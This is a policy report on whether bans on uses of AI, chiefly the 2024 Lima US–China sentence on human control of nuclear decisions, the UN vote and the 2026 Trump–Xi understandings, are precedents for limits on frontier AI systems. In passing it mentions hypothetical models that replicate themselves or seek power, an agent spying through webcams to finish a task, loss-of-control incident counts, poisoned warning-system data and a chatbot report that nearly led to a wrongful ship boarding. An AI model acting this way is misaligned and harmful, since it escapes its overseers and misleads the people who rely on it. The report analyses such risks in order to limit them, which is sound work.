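# Bans on uses of AI as precedents for limits on frontier AI systems

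## Bans on uses, bans on systems, and what a precedent can prove

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. Governments have already drawn some. The United States and China declared in 2024 that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Union has banned practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or a company rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. At the United Nations, states have been negotiating over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Nearly all of these limits forbid a use of AI. Many scientists and campaigners now want a different kind of limit, which would stop developers from building or releasing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that can do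 certain dangerous things.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025) urged governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers argue that the world would not be starting from scratch, citing the American–Chinese position on nuclear weapons, the EU's bans, a UNESCO recommendation and a Council of Europe treaty. How far these precedents support limits on frontier models depends on how closely they resemble such limits, and on what a state reveals about itself by accepting them.

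### Two rules side by side

A use-based prohibition forbids a purpose or application of AI, such as deciding on a nuclear launch, and leaves the underlying technology lawful. A system-based prohibition forbids building, releasing or running an AI system because of what it can do or how it behaves. An example is a ban on releasing any model able to replicate itself without permission.

The launch rule concerns the armed forces of a handful of states, and a government can obey it and still build any model it likes. The replication rule concerns developers, and a developer breaks it on the day of release, before any copy has escaped or anyone has been harmed. Someone therefore has to test the model before release. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists produced through a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing,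 puts that burden on developers, who would have to show by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross the line.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, similarly distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. Regulators typically enforce limits on uses by penalising violations afterwards, but for behaviours they can also impose design requirements beforehand. The council gives the example of an AI agent that must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. A rule aimed only at users would miss this harm, because the user has done nothing wrong.

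The same topic can be covered by a ban on uses or a ban on systems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists impersonation under both headings. As a banned use, a person may not direct an AI to impersonate somebody. As a limit on systems, an AI must be unable by design to pass itself off as human. The kind of ban therefore depends on who must do what, and when.

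Russell and his co-authors want a red line to be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. Replication is a fairly clear line, since the OECD essay describes it in terms of identifiable actions and outcomes. "Power-seeking" is less clear, because a tester would have to decide whether an agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job has crossed the line. But one participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the risk that motivated it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That study uses the term a little differently, for a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments.

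Developers may be unable to meet even a clear rule. The OECD essay concludes that they probably cannot prove that today's large language models will stay within a behavioural limit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers what a state could promise its rivals about its future AI, gives one reason why promises about capabilities are hard to keep: dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress. To guarantee their absence, a developer would have to remove or suppress them, which is much harder than not adding them. The alternative is to promise that the system will refuse to use such abilities, but reliable refusal is also an unsolved technical problem.

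Legislators have mostly banned uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU and Britain. Of the 127 prohibitions it identifies, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. These rules offer little to copy for limits on frontier systems, but the sample excludes the United States, China and all military rules, so it doesn't show what the states that matter most to frontier AI have done.

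### Models, systems and the general-purpose problem

An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is the product built around one or more models. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions from academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found the definitions often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can both apply to one product. The European Commission explains in its guidance on the Act that an AI agent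 typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system.

Two disputes that Sun and colleagues describe show why the distinction between systems and models matters to lawyers. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added elicited the obscene material. In Italy, the data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the system but not the model, in which the personal data may well have remained embedded.

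The distinction between banning a use and banning a system matters little when the system has only one purpose. If scoring citizens is illegal, a program that does nothing else has no lawful buyer, so the ban on the use is in effect a ban on the program. General-purpose models are different because, under the EU AI Act's definition, they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can integrate them into many products. Banning one of those tasks removes only a small part of the developer's market, whereas banning the model also deprives everyone of its lawful uses, such as medical and clerical work.

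Rules on use are also a poor match for abilities that are set in training. Every system built on a model inherits the model's abilities, and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, no single application reveals them all. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, wherever the user is. A rule on use applies to users one at a time, after the model has been released.

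### Statement, soft law, statute, treaty

The weakest legal form is the political statement, a public declaration by governments that creates no legal obligation, such as the American–Chinese position on nuclear weapons. The next weakest is soft law, which consists of recommendations, guidelines and codes that an institution adopts and expects others to follow, usually with no penalty for ignoring them. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. The Global Call counts this recommendation among existing red lines, but that overstates its effect, because adopting the recommendation did not ban either practice.

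A statute binds people and companies within a jurisdiction, and courts or regulators can punish violations. A firm that breaches the EU's prohibitions faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it, and they generally need domestic law to bind companies.

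The legal status of an AI rule is a poor guide to what it requires. The one binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in its text about loss of control over AI or about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They concluded that it imposed no duty directed at general-purpose models on the eight jurisdictions in their sample that had negotiated or signed it. Soft law, though not legally binding, sometimes has force in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms read ministry guidance as meaning "obey".

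### Why a good compliance record can mislead

States that sign and keep a limit on AI might not keep a stricter one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Their opponents, whom they named the managerial school, had observed that states mostly comply with international agreements although hardly anyone enforces them. The managerial school attributed breaches to vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness about what each party is doing.

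Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but disputed the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few wrong notes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but she has missed that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose their treaties, so a clean compliance record may mean only that no state attempted anything hard.

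The missing variable is what they call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow commitment, a promise to do what the party would have done anyway, has zero depth. Depth matters because, as it increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation, the harshest punishment in the model, can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

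Their evidence from arms control fits. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement allowed total warheads to rise by 50 to 70%. They also call the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shallow, citing 1994 research that found it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make. The Global Call offers the same protocol as proof that humanity can cooperate to avert catastrophe. Both can be right about the ozone layer, but if the 1994 finding holds, the protocol is much weaker evidence that states will accept a painful limit.

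Defenders of shallow agreements can reasonably reply that a first agreement gives officials a channel, a shared vocabulary and some practice in reporting to one another, and that harder commitments can follow. The OECD essay similarly argues that red lines would build trust and lay the groundwork for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. Downs and colleagues also allow that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. World trade rules developed this way, from a loose post-war agreement to an organisation with deeper rules, but members also gave the new organisation quicker and more automatic sanctions. The Mediterranean states' plan against pollution made no such progress. Its negotiators reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. Since a shallow start can lead to either outcome, a precedent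 should be judged by whether a later agreement required more.

A hypothetical example shows how much a signature on a pledge can reveal about a state's willingness to accept burdensome limits on AI. Suppose 300 of 1,000 states would accept such limits, so the probability that any one of them is willing is 0.3. All 1,000 are then offered a pledge that imposes no burden. If 95% of the willing states sign (285) and 80% of the unwilling states do too (560), then 285 of the 845 signatories are willing. A signature therefore raises the probability that a state is willing from 0.3 to about 0.34.

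If the pledge instead imposes a real burden, some willing states object to the details and only 60% of them sign, or 180. Of the unwilling states, 5% sign, or 35. The estimated probability that a signatory is willing rises to 180 out of 215, or about 0.84. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two signing rates, which is 12 to 1 here and only about 1.2 to 1 for the free pledge. Refusal can also be informative. Only 15 willing states refused the free pledge, against 140 unwilling ones, so the estimate for a state that refuses it drops to about 0.10.

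In one respect, the calculation overstates how much precedents prove, because it treats willingness to accept burdensome limits as a single trait. A government that gives up live facial recognition on its streets may have made a real sacrifice and still be unwilling to hold back a model when its rivals are about to release a similar one.

### Five questions for every case

How much a limit proves as a precedent depends on what the state gave up, whom the limit binds and what it exempts. Judging what the state gave up means guessing, from its plans and practice at the time, what it would have done without the limit. The limit may bind a government, the firm that deploys a product or the developer that trained the model, and a country with no frontier developer gives up little by forbidding frontier development at home. The usual exemption is for national security, which places military, defence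 or intelligence activity outside a law's reach.

Verification is the means by which one party can check that another is keeping its commitment. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues coded, 56% of prohibitions do not address verification, and most of the rest leave the regulated party to monitor itself. The design of a rule can make a large difference to compliance. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where few could see them, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues add that the inspector could also detain the ship, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

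A breach may go unanswered even when it is detected. Japan broke the naval limits it had accepted at Washington in the 1920s, often in secret. American officials knew of some violations and suspected others, but domestic politics kept them from responding.

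## The 2024 US–Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Campaigners cite a one-sentence US–Chinese position as an existing red line. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that military AI carries risks and that states should develop it prudently and responsibly, but this does not commit either country to anything specific.

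The presidents signed nothing, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the Chinese summary "echoed this point". The UN General Assembly has since quoted the sentence as an affirmation by both countries.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the same day that the agreement was the first such statement by the two countries and a good place to start in reducing nuclear risk, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field. Asked whether China had changed its position, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement when Biden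 and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and now they did. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it forward.

### What each side had said before

The United States had already made a broader commitment in 2022, when it joined Britain and France in promising to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. France repeated that wording on behalf of all three governments in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered to a UN committee. The framework accompanying the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI also forbade government agencies to use AI to remove the human from those actions.

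In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed the month after the Lima meeting, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires a positive human action. A statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition with a penalty, but this one is in a statute, so a new president cannot withdraw it as easily as a memorandum.

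China had been much more reluctant to discuss the matter with Washington. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In July China broke off separate talks on reducing nuclear risk, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter said that China had refused weeks earlier to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan neither confirmed nor disputed this, and told the reporter to ask the Chinese why.

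### Which step of a launch the sentence covers

The decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a sequence that runs from a warning of attack to a launch. Militaries carry out that sequence through nuclear command, control and communications, a network of sensors, computers, people and radio links. The table compares the Lima sentence with the pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

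| Step | What happens | Lima sentence | Three-power pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars collect signals | Not covered | Covered where critical to the decision |
| Warning | Software and crews judge whether a signal is a missile | Not covered | Covered |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is real, how large it is and who launched it | Not covered | Covered |
| Advice | Commanders present the leader with options | Not covered | Covered |
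| Decision | The leader orders a launch or declines to | Covered | Implied |
| Transmission | The command system sends a coded order to the forces | Arguable | Covered |
| Execution | Crews authenticate the order and launch | Arguable | Covered |

The Lima sentence arguably covers the transmission and execution of an order, because control over a decision may include control over how it is carried out. A leader would hardly be in control if a machine could alter an order on the way or send one unprompted. The case for covering the steps before the decision is weaker, because nothing in the sentence concerns how a leader comes to believe that an attack is under way.

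Militaries have most reason to use AI in those earlier steps, which consist largely of sorting data quickly. Daryl Kimball, who directs an American advocacy group, quotes two commanders of the US nuclear forces in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). One said in October 2024, a month before Lima, that advanced AI and data analytics provide "decision advantage". In March 2026 the current commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Neither officer described anything that would break the Lima pledge. Kimball worries that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

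AI could influence the decision in several ways even if a human makes it. The simplest is by raising a false alarm that looks reliable. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but reports a false one on one day in every thousand, and a real attack comes once in 100,000 days. Over that period the system raises about 101 alarms, of which 100 are false. It is right on 99.9% of days, but any particular alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. A leader who has been told the system is 99.9% accurate, and who has a few minutes to respond, could easily think the alarm is 99.9% likely to be real.

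Experienced officers check a missile warning by asking whether there is a political crisis and whether a different kind of sensor shows the same thing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real first strike would involve many more, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov assessed warnings and had no authority to launch weapons, so a government could replace an officer like him with software and still keep the promise made at Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

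*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes other ways AI could mislead a leader. There is little data for training or testing a nuclear warning model, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Operators under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too much because it seems more objective than a colleague's. If software draws up the list of options and leaves out waiting for confirmation, the leader still decides, but from a list that favours launching.

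This is a weakness in the Lima sentence, but a wider pledge would not remove it. Human "involvement" in warning could mean an officer who checks the raw data, or one who clicks to accept whatever the software reports. The American, British and French wording covers the right steps but does not specify how much a person must do at each.

### Free promise or Chinese concession

The argument that the Lima pledge was a shallow commitment rests largely on what Sullivan said. If neither country was about to let AI decide on a launch, the pledge didn't require either to change its plans. The United States already had a stricter rule of its own. China's leaders keep the armed forces under the command of the Communist Party and have obvious reasons not to let a machine make the gravest military decision.

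However, WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that China had never said this before. DW, the German broadcaster, described the statement as the first of its kind by the two countries. It came four months after China had suspended talks on nuclear risk. If the reporter at Sullivan's briefing was right about Seoul, China had also refused to sign something similar only weeks earlier, so its position had changed in some way.

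The change was probably diplomatic. The promise would have restricted China's nuclear forces as little in 2023 as it did in 2024, so military concerns do not explain why agreement took another year. China may have disliked endorsing language that the United States and its allies had drafted, or it may have withheld its consent to use as a bargaining chip. Either would make Lima a real diplomatic concession that required no military sacrifice. For limits on frontier AI, this is encouraging evidence that Beijing and Washington can agree on a sentence while they are rivals. It is much weaker evidence that either would hold back a technology it wanted, because neither had to do so at Lima.

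The pledge is also just a political statement by two governments, and it places no duty on companies that supply AI models to their armed forces. It does not cover any use of AI in conventional war, although the American commander who spoke in October 2024 wanted AI to help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively.

A breach would be very hard to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show how officers and software divide the work inside a command bunker. RSIS notes that command systems are isolated and opaque by design. A state that opened its command system to inspectors would show a rival how to disrupt it. Even after a launch, outsiders might be unable to tell whether a person had made the decision. Biden and Xi announced no penalty for a breach and no procedure for raising a suspected one. A government that suspected its rival of automating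 might automate more of its own system to avoid being slower.

The American position has nevertheless outlasted the administration that negotiated it. France repeated the three-power pledge at the United Nations in October 2025, speaking for the Trump administration as well. Promises that require no sacrifice may be easier to keep across a change of president, since a successor gains nothing by abandoning them.

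### Russia and Perimeter

Russia, which took no part in the Lima statement, inherited the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union brought the system, Perimeter, into service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. In the usual account, leaders switch it on during a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and cannot reach the military command, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire rockets that, while in flight, broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

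Perimeter is a useful test of the Lima wording, although it is not AI as RSIS defines the term. That definition covers systems trained on large sets of data and excludes those that follow rules programmed in advance. If Russia adopted the same sentence, it could say that a human decides when the leader switches Perimeter on, and that humans decide again when the crew fires the rockets. If Russia then replaced the crew with software, it could still point to the leader's decision. The sentence does not specify whether a person must decide at the moment of launch or may decide hours earlier, subject to conditions that a machine then checks.

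Russia has made a similar complaint about the vocabulary, though not about Perimeter. Its delegate told a UN committee in October 2025 that governments had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, and that any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to many interpretations (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, a machine-made record). He also wanted the subject discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons, as part of broader talks on strategic stability. His point about definitions is fair, though the argument is also convenient for a government that does not wish to be bound.

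### The General Assembly vote

Russia made its statement in response to a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which would have extended the principle well beyond Lima. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also takes note of the Lima sentence and urges other governments to make similar declarations.

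The text placed little burden on states. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and this one calls only for states to report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Mexico pointed out that it created no new process and cost nothing. Egypt's delegate complained afterwards that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-armed states had still not supported it, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

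The committee voted 115 to 8 for the resolution on 31 October 2025, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

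They gave different reasons, and hardly any of them defended letting a machine decide. The United States, Britain and France said that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the same statement repeated their commitment to human control. China's reasoning was similar, according to RSIS. Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks outside command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose about them.

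India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained because governments do not yet share an understanding of the concepts, because AI might improve command systems, and because it did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Some states without nuclear weapons had related doubts. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text took too little account of what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular.

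The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all said that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but all declined to support a resolution that extended human control to the systems around that decision. The resolution's breadth cannot fully explain the American, British and French votes, because their own pledge already covers informing and executing the decision. They may have been more troubled by the request to publish policies, or by the prospect of other countries setting the terms. RSIS interprets the opposition as a sign that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, which the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid.

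The American vote on a companion resolution fits that reading. The United States voted for a text on military AI in general in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reports. It was objecting to international rule-making on AI in general, and that objection would apply even more strongly to limits on frontier models.

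### The 2026 treaty review

The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026. In the meantime, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review how states were carrying it out. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and the conference gave them a chance to discuss human control among themselves, as Russia had proposed. Conditions for restraint were poor when it opened, since the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals had expired in February.

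On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the conference that his government had made detailed proposals both to Russia and China and among the five. They concerned possible first steps "on transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing", in the words Davenport quotes, and Yeaw's list did not name AI. A pledge on human control could count as risk reduction, which is how Sullivan had presented the Lima sentence. But diplomats told Davenport's magazine that they could not confirm that the United States had delivered any written proposal.

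## The 2026 US–Chinese understandings on military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. After the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. This would extend the Lima promise far beyond nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's word, and China's state news agency did not mention the agreement in its published accounts of the meeting.

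### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017, while the nuclear treaty conference was still meeting in New York. The leaders discussed technology only lightly, and neither government's readout explicitly mentioned it, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump told reporters on Air Force One that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, which The Next Web interpreted as more of a procedural signal than a policy announcement.

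The one result on AI emerged on 19 May, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). This mostly revived an older arrangement, since the governments had held such talks in Geneva in 2024. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more positive, and credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. But four months later the two sides had still signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

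### Washington: a channel for incidents

Bessent, who led the American side in trade talks with China, also took charge of AI. He met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed AI alongside trade. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

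The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. He objects that "artificial" makes a real technology sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. The dialogue is therefore not specifically about systems more capable than humans, although it could cover them.

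Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The threshold matters because minor incidents are common. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, cites a British organisation's count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents by August, including 306 in July. That is about ten a day in July, far too many for a crisis line. According to Huxiu, the governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

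CNN reported in September that an intelligence analyst in the American special operations forces had used a chatbot earlier in the year to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

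CNN published its story on the near miss two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu suggests on that basis that the near miss led to the incident channel. The timing is weak evidence, since Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that the two sides had already agreed on a channel in principle in May. But the near miss happened in the spring, so it may still have influenced American officials before it became public.

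It is also unclear whether the channel would have helped. The United States could have told China nothing, on the grounds that an operation cancelled in time was not an incident. If the boarding had gone ahead, a quick explanation might have prevented retaliation. American and Chinese commentators both compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which was set up for roughly that purpose in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Like the hotline, the channel helps governments manage accidents but does not forbid anything.

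Accounts also differ on whether the channel exists yet. On 28 September, Huxiu described it as still a concept, with no clear indication of who would answer on the Chinese side. A week later, Chinese television broadcast Rudd's understanding that it was already running. Separately from the AI agreement, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to the Chinese list of the summit's outcomes in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

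### Shenzhen: Bessent's account and China's

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

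These are three different promises. A rule about any military decision would cover the route of a supply truck. A rule against autonomy in major actions would not cover the truck's route but would apply throughout an attack. A rule about launching an operation could stop applying once the operation was under way. Speaking on television, Bessent may not have chosen his words as carefully as the drafter of a communiqué would, and the interview does not establish which promise the presidents made.

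The Chinese accounts contain no pledge about military action. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a readout that also appeared on the Chinese military's website, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributed this to Xi alone, and he did not mention armed forces. A fuller version, which Guangming Online (2026) republished the next day, has "security risks" instead, probably only a difference in translation, since one Chinese word covers both safety and security. It adds that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence.

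The table compares what the two sides said in September and November. The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article that quotes both governments' announcements.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks (September) | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
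| Next session (September) | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Both presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
| Major military operations (November) | None should start without a human involved | Not mentioned |

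The differences in September are small. The White House announced that China had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference in November is much larger, because it concerns whether there was a military agreement at all.

Xinhua's omission suggests that Beijing was at least not ready to commit itself to Bessent's wording. Xinhua did report another agreement from the Shenzhen meeting, to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Chinese media have also publicised a military pledge before. State television, for example, repeated the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as recently as October. But the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that his officials did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military pledge.

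In the remarks that Reuters reported, Bessent described an agreement between the presidents but did not refer to a joint document. Both Xinhua readouts are China's own summary of the presidents' conversation. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase appears neither in the Xinhua readouts nor in Bessent's reported remarks. It could be another name for the military understanding or refer to rules that officials have yet to write. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

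It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met. Huxiu expected a session in Shenzhen in November, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned one when describing the summit there. A conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a meeting of officials, who would have to work out what the terms mean.

### What counts as "major" and "involved"

A commander could send 200 drones against a column of tanks and let each drone choose its own target. Because a human launched the operation, the commander would have kept the promise, read narrowly. If a person had to approve every target and took 30 seconds over each, one operator would need 100 minutes, longer than many small attack drones can fly. Ten operators could finish in ten minutes, but only if the enemy did not jam their radio links. The commander might also send the drones in twenty groups of ten and argue that no group amounted to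 a major operation.

Missile defence leaves even less time. A missile travelling at two kilometres a second arrives 50 seconds after a radar detects it 100 kilometres away. If dozens arrive together, a crew cannot judge each one, so it may switch the battery to automatic beforehand. The crew is involved in that it made that choice, much as a Russian leader would be involved after switching on Perimeter. Most people would not call intercepting a single missile a major action, but a mistake can be serious. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery with a human crew mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both airmen.

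In a cyber operation, nobody may know beforehand whether the action is major. An officer might tell an AI agent to disable one radar station, and the agent might get in through a power company that also supplies hospitals. The officer would not have chosen the route or foreseen the damage. Conventional malware has already spread in this way. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it crippled companies around the world. Intelligence agencies also carry out many cyber operations, which a government could say are not military.

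The cargo ship case shows how little "involved" may require. An analyst wrote the report with a chatbot, officers acted on it and troops prepared to board. Humans would have been involved throughout even if the troops had boarded the wrong ship. A second person prevented a confrontation by looking at the evidence and using their influence to stop the operation. A useful rule would require someone in that role. Lima's "human control" comes closer to requiring this than Bessent's "involved", so the new understanding may demand less of the humans, although it covers more kinds of force.

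How much either country gave up depends on what the promise means. If it means only that a person must start each major operation, it commits them to little, because commanders had little reason to let software start a war. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 already required weapons designers to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a person must take part in every military decision that AI makes, the promise would rule out many automatic defences and most swarms. This second reading seems unlikely, because two rival powers would probably not leave a treasury secretary to announce such a strict limit on television.

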